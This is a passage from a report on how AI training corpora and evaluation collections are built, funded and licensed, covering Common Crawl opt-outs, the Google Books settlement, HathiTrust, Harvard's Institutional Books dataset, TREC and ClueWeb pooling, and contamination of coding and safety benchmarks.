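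Blocking by websites also changes the kind of news that crawlers can collect. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* covers 3,668 news outlets rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked OpenAI's GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. GPTBot was blocked by 58.0% of neutral outlets, 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning outlets. Common Crawl probably loses less, because many sites that block GPTBot do not block CCBot. Lawenda found that the share of sites refusing named AI crawlers that also blocked CCBot ranged from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland.

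A website can opt out of AI training without blocking the crawl. In August or early September 2026, Shoptet, an e-commerce platform popular in the Czech Republic and Slovakia, changed its default settings, and most of its shops now have a robots.txt line that allows search but disallows AI training. CCBot may still copy those shops, so developers who use the crawl have to check for the line. They can do so because Common Crawl publishes the robots.txt files it collects with each crawl. By contrast, the robots.txt file that Cloudflare offers its customers blocks CCBot, so sites that use it drop out of the archive for everyone, including historians and linguists.

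Common Crawl tries to influence whether site owners block its crawler, CCBot. On its blog, the organization tells businesses that blocking CCBot may be hiding them from AI search, and in 2026 it published a free guide to checking whether AI systems can reach a site.

### Removal requests and *The Atlantic*'s report

Some publishers want their articles removed from past crawls as well. Baack reports that the *New York Times* pressed Common Crawl to remove its articles after many of them turned up in the archive. In 2025 Common Crawl began publishing a list of every legal opt-out request it had received. Common Crawl's director had told Baack that they opposed "ripping pages out of the internet" to change what language models do, and that any restriction should apply when someone uses the data.

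In November 2025 the American magazine *The Atlantic* accused Common Crawl of deceiving publishers. According to the encyclopedia article *Common Crawl Foundation*, the magazine found that the organisation had falsely claimed to respect paywalls and honour removal requests. Common Crawl responded the same month in a post titled *Setting the Record Straight*, calling several of the magazine's claims false and misleading, including the charge that it had "lied to publishers".

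The dispute over paywalls may be partly about what counts as bypassing one. Many news sites send the whole article to every visitor and rely on a script in the browser to hide the text from people who have not paid. A crawler that saves the HTML without running the script keeps the full article. It does this without logging in or breaking a technical barrier, but it still copies text that the publisher meant to sell. A publisher can prevent this by blocking CCBot or by sending the full text only to subscribers.

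Common Crawl stores pages in a way that makes them hard to remove. Each crawl consists of 100,000 WARC files, and the software scatters pages among them almost at random. If a newspaper had 100,000 pages in one crawl, they would be spread over about 63,000 files, which together hold more than 50 terabytes of compressed data. To delete the pages, staff would have to rewrite all of those files, then do the same for every other crawl that contains the newspaper. There are more than a hundred crawls in total. Deleting the newspaper from the index that people use to look up addresses would be much easier, but anyone who downloaded whole files would still receive the articles.

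Outsiders can check which of these has happened, because the files are public. A publisher that suspects its pages are still in the files can look up their old positions in an earlier copy of the index and fetch those parts. Removal does not affect copies that other people have made, such as C4, or the models trained on C4.

### Who pays for Common Crawl

Elbaz paid for Common Crawl almost alone for about fifteen years and has chaired it throughout. The organisation had one employee around 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3, and three when Baack collected material for the study. It could manage with so few because crawling is cheap compared with running a library. Amazon hosts the archive as part of its open data programme. In early 2023 the crawler fetched pages with 20 rented machines, and storing its database of 25 billion addresses cost $40 a month. The British deposit libraries, which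 must also preserve their copies and provide reading rooms, expected to spend about £30 million on online works over ten years.

Since 2023 Common Crawl has raised more money and hired more staff. *Common Crawl Foundation* lists the Elbaz family's trust and "significant donations from the AI industry" as the foundation's sources of income. AI companies that donate have an interest in the archive, since they would otherwise have to collect more pages themselves. Publishers who want to sell licences to the same companies can reasonably doubt that Common Crawl is neutral.

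There is little sign that the donors have shaped what the crawler collects. Ostendorff found no relation between crawl depth and usefulness for training in any of six crawls from 2021 to 2024, as one would expect from a general sample of the web. But most of those crawls took place before the gifts arrived or soon afterwards. The crawl policy that Ostendorff proposes would give AI developers more of the pages they want, and linguists and historians a less general sample. No law or contract gives those users a say in the choice. Baack recommends a formal procedure for outsiders to request changes to the crawl.

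## Library books as AI datasets in the United States

Common Crawl copies pages that their owners have put online. Most modern books are not on the open web, but Google and the university libraries whose books it scanned hold the text of millions of them. HathiTrust, the universities' shared digital library, now has more than 19 million volumes. Since 2008, Google, authors, publishers and libraries have tried to open such scans to computer analysis, but a judge stopped the most ambitious plan.

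### The Google Books settlement

The Authors Guild and a group of publishers sued Google in 2005, and in 2008 the parties proposed a settlement that covered far more than the search service in dispute. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Scoreboard FB* (2011), readers could have opened the scans for free at terminals inside libraries, and libraries could have subscribed to remote access. A new Book Rights Registry would have paid royalties to authors.

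The settlement also provided for a research corpus, a copy of the scanned books held at up to two host institutions, where approved researchers could run programs on the text. The parties called this non-consumptive research, meaning computer analysis in which nobody reads substantial parts of a book for its content. Permitted work included linguistic analysis, search indexing and automated translation. Developers were already training translation software on large bodies of text in 2008, so the corpus could have been used to train some early AI systems.

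Opposition to the Google Books settlement was heavy, with nearly 500 interventions from rightsholders and other groups and a reported 6,800 people opting out, according to Bennett Jones' *Google Books Settlement Rejection*. The Justice Department was concerned about orphan works, books whose rightsholders nobody can identify or find. CAA's *Federal Judge Rejects Google Book Settlement* (2011) explains that only Google would have gained the right to profit from these books, because competitors could not ask the missing owners for a licence.

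Judge Denny Chin rejected the settlement on 22 March 2011. The lawsuit was a class action, in which a few plaintiffs represent everyone in the same position. It concerned scanning and snippets, but the settlement would also have licensed whole books for future sale. JD Supra reports that Chin held this forward-looking part went beyond what Rule 23, the federal rule on class actions, lets a court approve. He also found that it would have rewarded Google for copying without permission.

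Under the settlement, authors who did nothing would have licensed their books, which was the main difficulty. Chin wrote that an opt-in settlement would answer many of the objections. But the owner of an orphan work cannot opt in, so an opt-in corpus would have excluded those books, which nobody else could license either. Norway's Bookshelf agreement also covers authors who have said nothing, but it does so under a statute. Chin thought that Congress should decide such matters, and Congress has not passed an orphan works law since.

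LLRX's *A Guide For the Perplexed Part IV* (2011) predicted that the ruling would protect libraries from a Google monopoly but make a comprehensive research tool less likely to exist. Both predictions have held up fairly well. Google won the lawsuit and could keep scanning, but Howard's *What Happened to Google's Effort to Scan Millions of University Library Books?* (2017) reported that the public still lacked easy, full access to the books.

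### HathiTrust's non-consumptive research

The libraries kept the idea of non-consumptive research. In 2011 HathiTrust set up a research centre with the University of Illinois and Indiana University. In 2018, after the courts had approved full-text search, the centre extended its tools to books in copyright.

Its most powerful tool is the data capsule, which HathiTrust Research Center's *HTRC Data Capsule Environment* describes as a virtual machine, a simulated computer on the centre's own servers. A researcher brings the text of chosen volumes into the capsule and runs programs on it there, but cannot take the text out. The centre reviews any results the researcher wants to take out and releases only those that meet its policy. A historian could, for example, take out a table showing how often novels of the 1950s mention television.

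According to *Creating a Policy Framework for Analytic Access to In-Copyright Works*, the people who drafted the rules interpreted the Google Books ruling as requiring that reconstructing a book be sufficiently difficult, but not impossible. Users must promise not to use the tools to read books. Under HathiTrust's *Non-Consumptive Use Policy*, scholars must judge for themselves whether their research is fair use, and the centre may refuse any export.

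This approach suits word counts better than language models. A small program that sorts novels by genre would probably pass review. A language model is harder to judge because it may be able to repeat passages, and a reviewer cannot find them by looking through billions of numbers. The centre would have to test the model with prompts and accept that the tests might miss something. Training a large model also takes far more computing power than most text analysis.

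Only researchers at HathiTrust's member institutions can use capsules on the in-copyright books, and capsules are the only way to analyse those books by computer. HathiTrust announced in its *HTRC Transition FAQ* that it would stop funding the research centre at the end of 2026 because many members had rarely used its services. Illinois and Indiana will no longer hold the full collection for research. HathiTrust had not decided whether to offer a service similar to the capsules afterwards, so researchers could be without one from January 2027.

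### From scan to dataset at Harvard

Harvard avoided most of these restrictions by releasing only books that are out of copyright. In June 2025, the Institutional Data Initiative at Harvard Law School Library released a dataset of 983,004 volumes and 242 billion tokens, described in *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025). Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, so the Harvard books would make up under 2% of a training set that size.

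The team first had to get the scans back from Google, which had digitised Harvard's books since 2006. Google's system listed 1,075,899 volumes. The team had to ask Google to convert most of them into a downloadable form, and the transfer took at least 15 days. The team could not retrieve 70,922 volumes, at least some of which Google had probably never scanned.

HathiTrust keeps its own copy of Harvard's scans under the same barcodes and records each book's copyright status, so the team could look it up automatically instead of researching a million books itself.

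| Status in HathiTrust's records | Volumes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public domain, or public domain in the United States | 983,510 | 91.4% |
| Unknown | 75,353 | 7.0% |
| Known to be in copyright | 16,902 | 1.6% |
| Other | 134 | 0.01% |

The first row includes books whose owners have waived their rights. Removing those without usable text left 983,004 volumes. Most of the volumes of unknown status had no HathiTrust record.

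A book that is free to use in the United States may still be in copyright elsewhere. If a French author published a novel in 1920 and died in 1960, American copyright has expired but French copyright lasts until the end of 2030. Cargnelutti and colleagues leave users to check this.

**Deduplication.** Libraries often own several copies or near-identical editions of a book. The team used Simhash, a method designed to give similar texts similar short fingerprints, and grouped volumes whose fingerprints matched exactly. It then separated matches that were in different languages or differed in length by 15% or more. In a manual check of 100 groups, 97% were correct. The team identified 41,366 volumes, or 3.8% of the collection, as surplus copies. It left them in the dataset and listed their barcodes so that developers can remove them and scholars comparing editions can keep them.

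**Text correction.** Google's software had turned the page images into text line by line, leaving words hyphenated at line ends and sentences interrupted by page numbers and running heads. The team used Phi-4, a Microsoft language model, to label 235,168 lines from sample pages as paragraph text, headings, page numbers and so on. The team then trained a much smaller model on most of these labels and tested it on the rest, where the smaller model matched Phi-4 71% of the time. That figure measures agreement with Phi-4, which also made mistakes.

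The small model labelled 18.4 billion lines from about 860,000 books in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish, and other software used the labels to rebuild the paragraphs. This took about five days on a single Apple chip. An average sentence length of at least 500 characters suggests that the software could not tell where sentences ended. The process reduced the number of mainly English volumes with such long averages from 3,001 to 480. The model found 7 million page numbers in 335 million pages, so many are probably still in the text. The process does not correct misread letters. Users get both the original and the corrected text, and can repeat the work because the team published its code.

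**Release terms.** Anyone may use the catalogue data. At launch, users had to accept a non-commercial licence and give their contact details to download the text. The team did not release the page images to the public but offered to share them with researchers and libraries. A licence cannot revive an expired copyright, so these terms probably bind people only as a contract they have accepted. They also make the dataset less open than its public-domain contents would allow. Cargnelutti and colleagues defend the small inconvenience as a way to build working relationships with users.

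### What old books leave out

About two-thirds of the collection has a usable date. Of those volumes, 89% date from 1820 to 1920, and more than half date from 1880 to 1910. This concentration results from copyright law rather than any judgement about quality. American copyright has expired on books published before 1931, and later books are out of copyright only in special cases, such as when the owner failed to renew it.

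The mix of languages reflects what Harvard bought. English supplies 43.8% of the tokens, German 17.3% and French 14.0%. German's share is about three times its share of Common Crawl's pages. Chinese makes up 4.7% of those pages but is not among the ten largest languages at Harvard, the smallest of which is Hebrew at 1.0%. The collection is still useful for some languages that have little text online. The team detected more than a million tokens in each of 230 languages, although automatic detection makes mistakes with rare ones. It also found books that print a text beside its translation, which developers of translation systems need. One of these books was catalogued as Latin but was 61% French.

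Literature and language make up 24% of the volumes, law 13%, philosophy, psychology and religion together 12%, and science 11%. Only 3% are medical and 2% technological. A model trained only on these books would learn nothing about antibiotics, and much of the law it learned would no longer be in force.

Cargnelutti and colleagues warn that the books contain racism, sexism and colonial attitudes. Filtering out offensive words would not remove the bias in who wrote them. Few women, and very few people living under colonial rule, could get a book published and into Harvard's library in 1890, so much of the corpus's material on India or West Africa probably comes from European and American authors. A public dataset limited to books whose copyright has expired will have this problem even if its makers document it carefully. They can reduce it by adding modern books, which means relying on fair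 use or paying for a licence.

### The Public Interest Corpus

A group of librarians and lawyers has spent two years planning how to add modern books to AI datasets. In December 2024, the Mellon Foundation, a large American funder of the humanities, gave $350,000 to Authors Alliance and Northeastern University's library (Cohen, 2024, *Books, AI, and the Public Good*). Their project, the Public Interest Corpus, held workshops in Boston, New York and Oakland during 2025 and published its final report in April 2026.

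Authors Alliance's *The Public Interest Corpus* mainly recommends using an existing university-owned service, with HathiTrust as the natural candidate, instead of founding a new organisation. HathiTrust's executive director, Mike Furlough, sat on the project's advisory board, but the choice is sensible in any case, since no other non-profit has so many scanned books with a tested legal position. The service would also coordinate negotiations with companies that digitise books.

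The planners proposed different access for different users. They wanted to serve academic and non-profit researchers first, and workshop participants discussed how commercial users might gain access later.

| Users | Proposed access |
|---|---|
| Academic and non-profit researchers | Full text in bulk, including books in copyright, under a data-sharing agreement |
| Students and the public | Tools for finding books and exploring them with AI |
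| Companies | No full-text service at first; workshop participants suggested separate prices |

In *A Framework for Books and AI in the Public Interest*, Cohen (2026) adds that the service should check users' identities, keep the data in a secure system and act against behaviour that might infringe copyright. Cohen, who is dean of Northeastern's library and co-wrote the report, also expects people to want to work with ten or a thousand books at a time, for a course or a thesis. These users would query the collection through a chatbot, without needing to download it.

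The legal strategy is to stay within the rulings that allowed computer analysis of whole books, and to treat the 2025 decisions in favour of Anthropic and Meta as extending those rulings to AI training. The planners saw ROSS, then only a trial court ruling, as a warning about competing commercial products. The Third Circuit has since upheld it, which strengthens the reason for keeping the service non-commercial. The planners also advised extra care over old digitisation contracts, commercial uses of the results and researchers without a university to vouch for them.

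Contracts may be a bigger obstacle than copyright. Google's contracts have sometimes limited what libraries could do with its scans of their books, and HathiTrust warns readers that books digitised by Google may carry restrictions on reusing the images and text, even where copyright has expired. Participants at the New York workshop urged libraries to remove embargoes and vague clauses from such contracts, according to Authors Alliance's *The Public Interest Corpus Update* (2025).

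The data-sharing agreement also has to let researchers repeat one another's experiments while forbidding them from passing on books in copyright. The service could make this possible by keeping reference datasets that any approved researcher can open. It is harder to decide whether a researcher may publish a model trained on the books or license it to a company, and participants in the Authors Alliance workshop in Oakland left that question to the drafters of the agreement.

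The planners want authors, publishers, researchers and libraries of different sizes to have an equal chance to guide the service, with some in advisory roles. They have not published a constitution or said who would make the final decision if, for example, authors objected to something that lawyers considered fair use.

### Funding for the next stage

When the final report appeared, the team was still looking for money, and its summary contained no budget. Four months later, on 27 August 2026, Mellon awarded HathiTrust $5 million over five years for a project called Transparent Books. HathiTrust will look after the corpus, Northeastern will build the tools for search and text mining, and Authors Alliance will lead on policy and consult authors and researchers (Authors Alliance, 2026).

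The grant funds improvements to catalogue records and text quality, as well as verified text and images for non-commercial research, including specialised language models. It does not settle how researchers will access in-copyright books. In October 2026, HathiTrust was still recruiting a specialist to advise on legal and ethical questions such as language model training, according to its job posting *Senior Specialist, Copyright and Information Policy*.

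The $5 million grant is modest for this work. It comes to $1 million a year, about a quarter of what Norway pays for newspaper text alone, and includes no payment to authors. The planners expected members' contributions to supply most of the income after a start-up phase of four to five years. HathiTrust has over 200 members, most of which pay between $6,600 and $13,000 a year. To replace the grant, each would have to pay about $5,000 more, an increase of roughly three-quarters for those paying $6,600. Members that rarely used the old research centre may be reluctant to pay more.

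### AI companies' money and the libraries' statement

Technology companies are the other source of funds. Cargnelutti and colleagues acknowledge funding from Microsoft and OpenAI for the Harvard initiative. In March 2025 OpenAI announced $50 million in grants, computing and access to its models for a group of research institutions, including Oxford's Bodleian Library and Boston Public Library, which both planned to use the support to digitise their collections. According to a *Library Journal* article reposted in beSpacific's *Archiving with AI*, AI companies are offering some libraries money for digitisation, and archives are still working out how to manage such projects responsibly.

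Leo Lo, who became head of the University of Virginia's library in 2025, learned that companies were asking research libraries for letters, photographs, oral histories and other unpublished material. Each library was judging these requests alone. Lo's library coordinated a *Statement of Shared Practice*, which took effect on 3 April 2026 for twelve months. It had twelve founding signatories, including Duke, Northwestern and Wisconsin-Madison.

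Signatories agree to treat money for digitisation and permission for AI training as separate agreements. They ask each company whether it wants to train a general model, adjust an existing one, test a model or let a system look documents up. They prefer the last because the library keeps control of the documents and can withdraw them. They presume against approving broad commercial training where the library would lose track of its material. They also use a confidential record to share information about the requests they receive.

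The statement is voluntary, has no penalties, and does not affect older digitisation contracts. It covers only archives and special collections, so it would not apply to a dataset of ordinary published books like Harvard's. The shared record excludes prices, probably because competition law makes it risky for institutions to compare what they charge. A small archive can therefore learn what rights a company usually asks for, but not whether the payment offered is fair.

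### Should libraries take the money?

Libraries have a very good precedent for accepting technology companies' money. Google paid to scan the books that became HathiTrust's core collection and Harvard's dataset, which no public body had offered to do. Authors Alliance's *Releasing The Public Interest Corpus Principles and Goals* (2025) acknowledges that mass digitisation will need private as well as public money. A library that scans old newspapers with OpenAI's money and posts them online gives every reader, historian and rival developer the same files, whereas refusing the money would leave the newspapers undigitised.

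Some librarians also doubt that they should act as gatekeepers. In Techdirt's *In The Vacuum Of AI Legislation, Libraries Have The Playbook* (2026), Katherine Klosek of the Association of Research Libraries restates the libraries' position that training on copyrighted works is generally fair use. A library that holds this view cannot easily claim a right to approve each use of a published book.

Google's scanning project is also part of the case against company funding, because its contracts still restrict some public-domain books nearly two decades later. Company funding can also bias coverage, even when every file is free, because the company influences what gets scanned first. It is likely to choose material that is plentiful and easy to process over, say, handwritten parish records in a minority language. Gifts can end when a company's priorities change, but the library must still store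 the files indefinitely.

Lo's objection is about trust. Someone who gave family letters to an archive in 1975 could not have imagined AI training, and the archive cannot remove the letters from a trained model. A user of the model also cannot trace an answer to the letter behind it. The objection is persuasive for unpublished papers, which often exist in one place and may concern living people, but much less so for an 1890 textbook that dozens of libraries own and anyone may copy.

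The terms of the contract matter more than who pays. For published books out of copyright, a library risks little by taking a company's money if it receives the complete files, may share them at once with anyone and gives the funder no exclusive period. For private papers, the donor's question remains even when the funding is generous. Because the statement separates the agreement on scanning from the agreement on training, a library can accept the first and refuse the second. A company that wants the material only for training may then withdraw its offer, and many archives would have to wait for a foundation or the state to pay.

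## Web crawls as shared test collections

Harvard's books and Norway's newspapers help developers train models. Researchers also need fixed collections on which to compare finished systems, and search engine researchers have long shared such collections. Since 1992 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly competition in which research groups test their search software on the same documents. In 2009 TREC began using ClueWeb, a series of fixed web crawls that Carnegie Mellon University distributes to researchers.

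### What a test collection contains

TREC grew out of a 1990 request from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, for a collection of about a million documents, which NIST describes as 100 times larger than any other public text database of the time. Donna Harman, the NIST researcher who built it, persuaded DARPA to let others use it too. According to *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010), the most widely used collections before TREC had at most about 12,000 documents. The first TREC had about 750,000.

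A test collection consists of documents, queries, and relevance judgements, which are people's decisions about which documents answer which query. A researcher uses a search engine to rank the documents for each query, then scores each ranking by where the relevant documents appear. One common score is precision at ten, the share of the first ten results that the judges marked relevant.

### Pooling

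Nobody can judge every document in a large collection for every query. The collection for the eighth TREC, in 1999, had about 525,000 newspaper and government documents and 50 queries, so complete judging would have taken about 26 million decisions. TREC therefore uses pooling, in which people judge only the documents that at least one competing system ranked near the top, and all other documents count as not relevant.

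Suppose three systems each return 100 results for a query. If the lists have no results in common, the judges read all 300 pages, but if 60 pages each appear in two lists, they read 240. In 1999 TREC pooled the top 100 results from 71 entries, so a query could have needed 7,100 judgements, but the lists overlapped so much that the average was about 1,740.

Pooling can underrate a system built later. Suppose a fourth system's first ten results include four pages that the judges marked relevant, three that they marked not relevant, and three that they never saw because none of the original systems found them. If those last three pages are in fact relevant, the new system's true precision is 70%, but it scores 40% because unjudged pages count as not relevant. An original system with a true precision of 50% would rank above it. Researchers relying on the collection might then abandon the better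 method because it finds relevant pages that older methods miss.

Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, tested whether the 1999 collection could still reliably evaluate newer systems. They ran five newer systems on it, three of them based on neural networks. Assessors then judged another 3,842 documents that the new systems, or 1999 entries left out of the original pool, had ranked in their top 50. Only 158 were relevant. The old judgements and the enlarged set ranked all 134 sets of results in almost the same order, with a correlation above 0.99.

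The result is reassuring about that collection, but the neural systems ranked only 52nd, 85th and 96th under the old judgements, and a stronger system might have found more unjudged relevant documents. The 1999 pool was also unusually thorough. In thirteen of that year's entries, team members steered the search by hand, and these entries contributed most of the relevant documents that only one team had found.

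Language models offer a cheap way to fill gaps in relevance judgments. In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judge every document that 11 search systems returned on four test collections. To imitate the traditional method, they left out one family of systems at a time and marked as not relevant any document that only that family had found. This reversed the order of 19 pairs of systems. Judging each added system's new documents removed all 19 errors.

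The remedy depends on the quality of the judge. The model's rankings agreed least with human ones on a collection of COVID-19 research that specialists had judged. When the team rejudged that collection with a different model, the two models disagreed on 27% of the documents but ranked the systems similarly. Anyone who maintains a collection this way therefore has to keep using the same judge or rejudge everything. They also need the original documents, which is a strong reason to freeze a crawl. Voorhees and colleagues could add judgements after more than twenty years because the 1999 documents had not changed.

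### The three ClueWeb crawls

| | ClueWeb09 | ClueWeb12 | ClueWeb22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 1.04 billion in ten languages | 733 million in English | 10 billion, about 40% in English |
| Collected | January and February 2009 | February to May 2012 | First half of 2022 |
| Selection | Crawl from about 28 million seeds, taking well-linked pages first | Crawl from 2.8 million seeds, mostly well-linked pages from the 2009 crawl | Sample from the index of Microsoft's Bing search engine |
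| Use | Research only, under a signed agreement | Research only, under a signed agreement | Research only, under a signed agreement |
| Fee, without shipping | $380, or $185 for 50 million pages | $380, or $185 for about 50 million pages | Text of 200 million pages free by download, or $310 on disk; $715 to $4,985 for larger packages |

The 2009 crawl started from pages that had scored well in an earlier crawl or that a commercial search engine had ranked highly for one of 4,000 sample queries, according to the Information Retrieval Facility's *ClueWeb09*. The 2012 crawl started from the best-linked of those pages, minus likely spam, so any bias towards well-linked sites carried over. Its makers added popular sites from six English-speaking countries, travel sites and links from Twitter, and used a commercial blacklist to keep out pornography and malware. The Lemur Project, the Carnegie Mellon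 group behind the crawls, reports that fewer than a dozen sites opted out. A similar crawl today would lose many more.

For the 2022 edition, Carnegie Mellon worked with Microsoft instead of running its own crawler. *ClueWeb22* (Overwijk, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) describes a Microsoft model that predicts how likely each page is to receive a satisfied click from a search engine user. The dataset includes 200 million pages from the most popular part of the index, 1.8 billion that people visit regularly and 8 billion that they visit less often. It leaves out the pages that hardly anyone visits, which make up most of what the crawler finds, because their quality was low and including them would have made the dataset too expensive to distribute.

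ClueWeb22 selected pages using Microsoft's click data, whereas Common Crawl ranks domains by links. About 14% of the pages in Common Crawl's July 2022 release were also among ClueWeb22's 10 billion. Many sites also limit how much an ordinary crawler can fetch but admit search engines because they want visitors. A sample that follows searchers' behaviour is well suited to testing search engines, but it would be a poor substitute for a national web archive, which is supposed to keep pages such as a village association's even if nobody clicks on them. Outsiders also cannot repeat the selection because they do not have Microsoft's click data.

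Pooling is much less reliable for large collections. The 1999 judges read about one document in 300 for each query. The same effort on ClueWeb09 would cover one page in 600,000 and probably leave many relevant pages unjudged. Voorhees and colleagues accept that pooling cannot stay reliable as collections grow unless the judging budget grows too. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) cites earlier evidence that small pools mislead because they favour systems that match words in a query's title.

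### Licences and versions

A research group that wants a ClueWeb crawl needs someone with authority to sign for its institution, and every person who uses the data signs a separate agreement. This takes two to six weeks. The Lemur Project refuses most requests to change the licence, because keeping university lawyers out of the process helps keep the price low. The fee covers disks and staff time. In 2009 TREC told competitors to expect to pay $790 for the first crawl on four disks, about twice the current price. At the prices in the Lemur Project's *The ClueWeb22 Dataset*, the whole 2022 crawl, including screenshots, would cost about $10,400 for three disk packages. Despite the paperwork, groups licensed 55 copies of the 2009 crawl in its first three months, according to the US National Science Foundation.

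The 2012 crawl also shows why a reference dataset needs version numbers. After shipping some copies, the Lemur Project found that it had processed some files twice. It removed about 140 million duplicate pages, or 16% of the collection, and called the result version 1.1. It kept the identifiers of the remaining pages, leaving gaps where the duplicates had been, and gave existing users a program to convert their copies. Relevance judgements refer to pages by identifier, so renumbering them would have made any existing judgements useless.

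### Contamination and SWE-bench Verified

TREC's yearly competition has a built-in defence against contamination. The judges read only what the systems return, so the answers do not exist until the teams submit results. Once NIST releases the judgements, anyone can use them, and a later team could train on them deliberately or by accident.

Openness therefore lets outsiders check and reuse a training corpus, but it can spoil a test by letting crawlers copy the questions and answers into the next corpus. In a search test, the sensitive parts are the queries and relevance judgements. It matters less if a model has already read the documents, because they came from the public web.

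The coding test SWE-bench Verified shows how fast the damage can happen. OpenAI published it in August 2024 as a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of each problem and the code from before the repair, and it passes if its own repair satisfies the project's tests. The projects, their discussions and the original repairs are all public, and AI developers train models on such code.

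In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, saying that the test no longer measured progress. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an experiment in which one model questioned three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. Each of the three could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem description, for some of the problems. Given a fragment of one description, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote out the human programmer's repair exactly.

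OpenAI also examined 138 problems that one of its models had often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Many of the tests rejected correct repairs, for example because they required a function name that the description did not mention. OpenAI considered these problems extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives a top score of 97% by September, which allows only 15 failures, so the leading model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty problems. Either it had seen the answers, or the faults were less serious than OpenAI thought.

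Vals AI, a company that tests models, no longer runs new models on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed". When Epoch, a research group, runs the test, it cuts off internet access and deletes each project's later history so that the model cannot look up the repair. This prevents cheating during the test but cannot remove what the model learned in training.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. The best pass rate on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. OpenAI had found less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro than in its predecessor, so a new test can fail for reasons that keeping it secret would not fix.

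### Hidden questions, controlled access and renewal

**Hidden prompts.** AILuminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how often a chatbot gives harmful answers in 12 categories of hazard. MLCommons has written more than 24,000 prompts per language. It publishes 12,000 for practice and keeps 12,000 secret for the official test. It also keeps the official test's grading software private. Under MLCommons' *Technical Users*, developers may use practice scores internally, but only official results can appear under the consortium's name.

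A body that keeps a hidden test has to run it on every model itself, year after year, and outsiders have to trust its grading. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because the problems were public. The keeper of a hidden test must pay to check it for faults or admit a trusted auditor. *AILuminate* (2025) describes how MLCommons has people rate a small percentage of the answers to check its automatic grader. MLCommons could also compare each model's scores on the public and hidden halves of its prompts. If the halves are equally hard, a model that does much better on the public half has probably trained on it.

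Testing can reveal the questions, because if the keeper sends its prompts to a model on a company's servers, the company receives them and could store them. The company will rarely hand over the model instead. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August that it would have one of its smaller Gemini models tested on confidential benchmarks in an environment meant to protect both sides. Its partners are MLCommons, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, OpenMined and AVERI.

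The ClueWeb licence controls access far more loosely than the reading-room limits on British web archives. It lets researchers hold the data on their own machines but keeps the files off the open web, where a crawler would find them. Whoever maintains a test could license its questions and answers in the same way, but would need staff to process the agreements and the will to act against anyone who broke one. OpenAI suggests protecting test files with passwords and adding canary strings, unusual pieces of text that developers can search for to remove the files from their training data. Like robots.txt, canary strings work only if developers choose to respect them.

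The keeper can also replace questions as they go stale. MLCommons (2026) says this takes quality measures for each prompt, to detect when it needs replacing, and a reserve of new prompts. The keeper also has to check that the new mixture still covers every hazard. If the collection is frozen instead, scores from 2012 and 2022 can be compared because they refer to the same test. A keeper who changes the questions has to run older models again to compare them with new ones, which is impossible once a developer has withdrawn the old model.

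A national library that trains language models and helps to test them, as Norway's did, also has to make sure that the test questions are not in its own web crawl.

### What TREC cost and what it was worth

NIST commissioned the study by Rowe and colleagues, who worked for the research institute RTI International. They compared the years 1991 to 2009 with an imagined history in which TREC had never existed, and used interviews and a web survey to ask researchers what its resources had been worth to them. Of the 404 people who replied, they analyzed only the 93 based in the United States. The respondents at companies represented 58% of what American firms spent on search research in 2008, and the respondents at universities represented 47% of what universities spent.

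| 1991 to 2009, in millions of 2009 dollars | |
|---|---|
| Cost to NIST and its partners | 29.0 |
| Researchers' cost of taking part | 1.0 |
| Benefits to the organisations surveyed | 105 |
| Benefits extended to other American organisations | 153 |

After discounting later years at 7%, the study found that each dollar spent had brought the organisations surveyed $3.35 in benefits, or $5.07 with the others included. These figures leave out benefits to people who use search engines. The researchers surveyed thought improvements due to TREC had saved Americans up to 3.15 billion hours of searching, but this estimate rests on their guess that TREC caused about a third of the progress in web search.

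The method probably overstates TREC's benefits. About 83% of the respondents had attended its workshops, and people who value a programme are more likely to answer a survey about it. They also put their own price on something they had received almost free. Even if respondents had overstated the benefits threefold, the lower estimate would still exceed the cost. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, credited TREC with reviving research on search but told the study's team that it had mattered less to web search since the early 2000s, because its collections had not kept up with the web's growth.

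### Who pays for AI tests

Public money paid for most of TREC, at an average of about $1.5 million a year, and National Science Foundation grants paid for the ClueWeb crawls of 2009 and 2012. Google and IBM lent computers for the 2009 crawl. For the 2022 crawl, Microsoft collected and processed the pages, and Carnegie Mellon University handled licences and distribution.

AI developers now pay for much of the work on tests of their own models. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and at least six review each of the 138 doubtful ones. It later had five engineers review each of 286 suspect problems in the test's successor. Together these come to more than 7,000 expert reviews for two tests that OpenAI no longer recommends. For its GDPval test, professionals write the tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the answers, an approach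 that OpenAI calls resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

A developer that pays for a test has an interest in the result. OpenAI, to its credit, published faults in a test it had created and on which its own models scored well, but it also decided when to stop using the test and what to recommend instead. NIST had no such interest when it ran TREC, because it had no search engine to sell. A public body could do the same for AI, though probably not on TREC's budget, since writing and checking a hard programming problem takes far more expert time than deciding whether a newspaper article answers a query. The grants for the ClueWeb crawls paid for datasets that researchers could keep using for a decade, whereas a hidden test needs money every year because its keeper has to run it on each new model and replace leaked questions.

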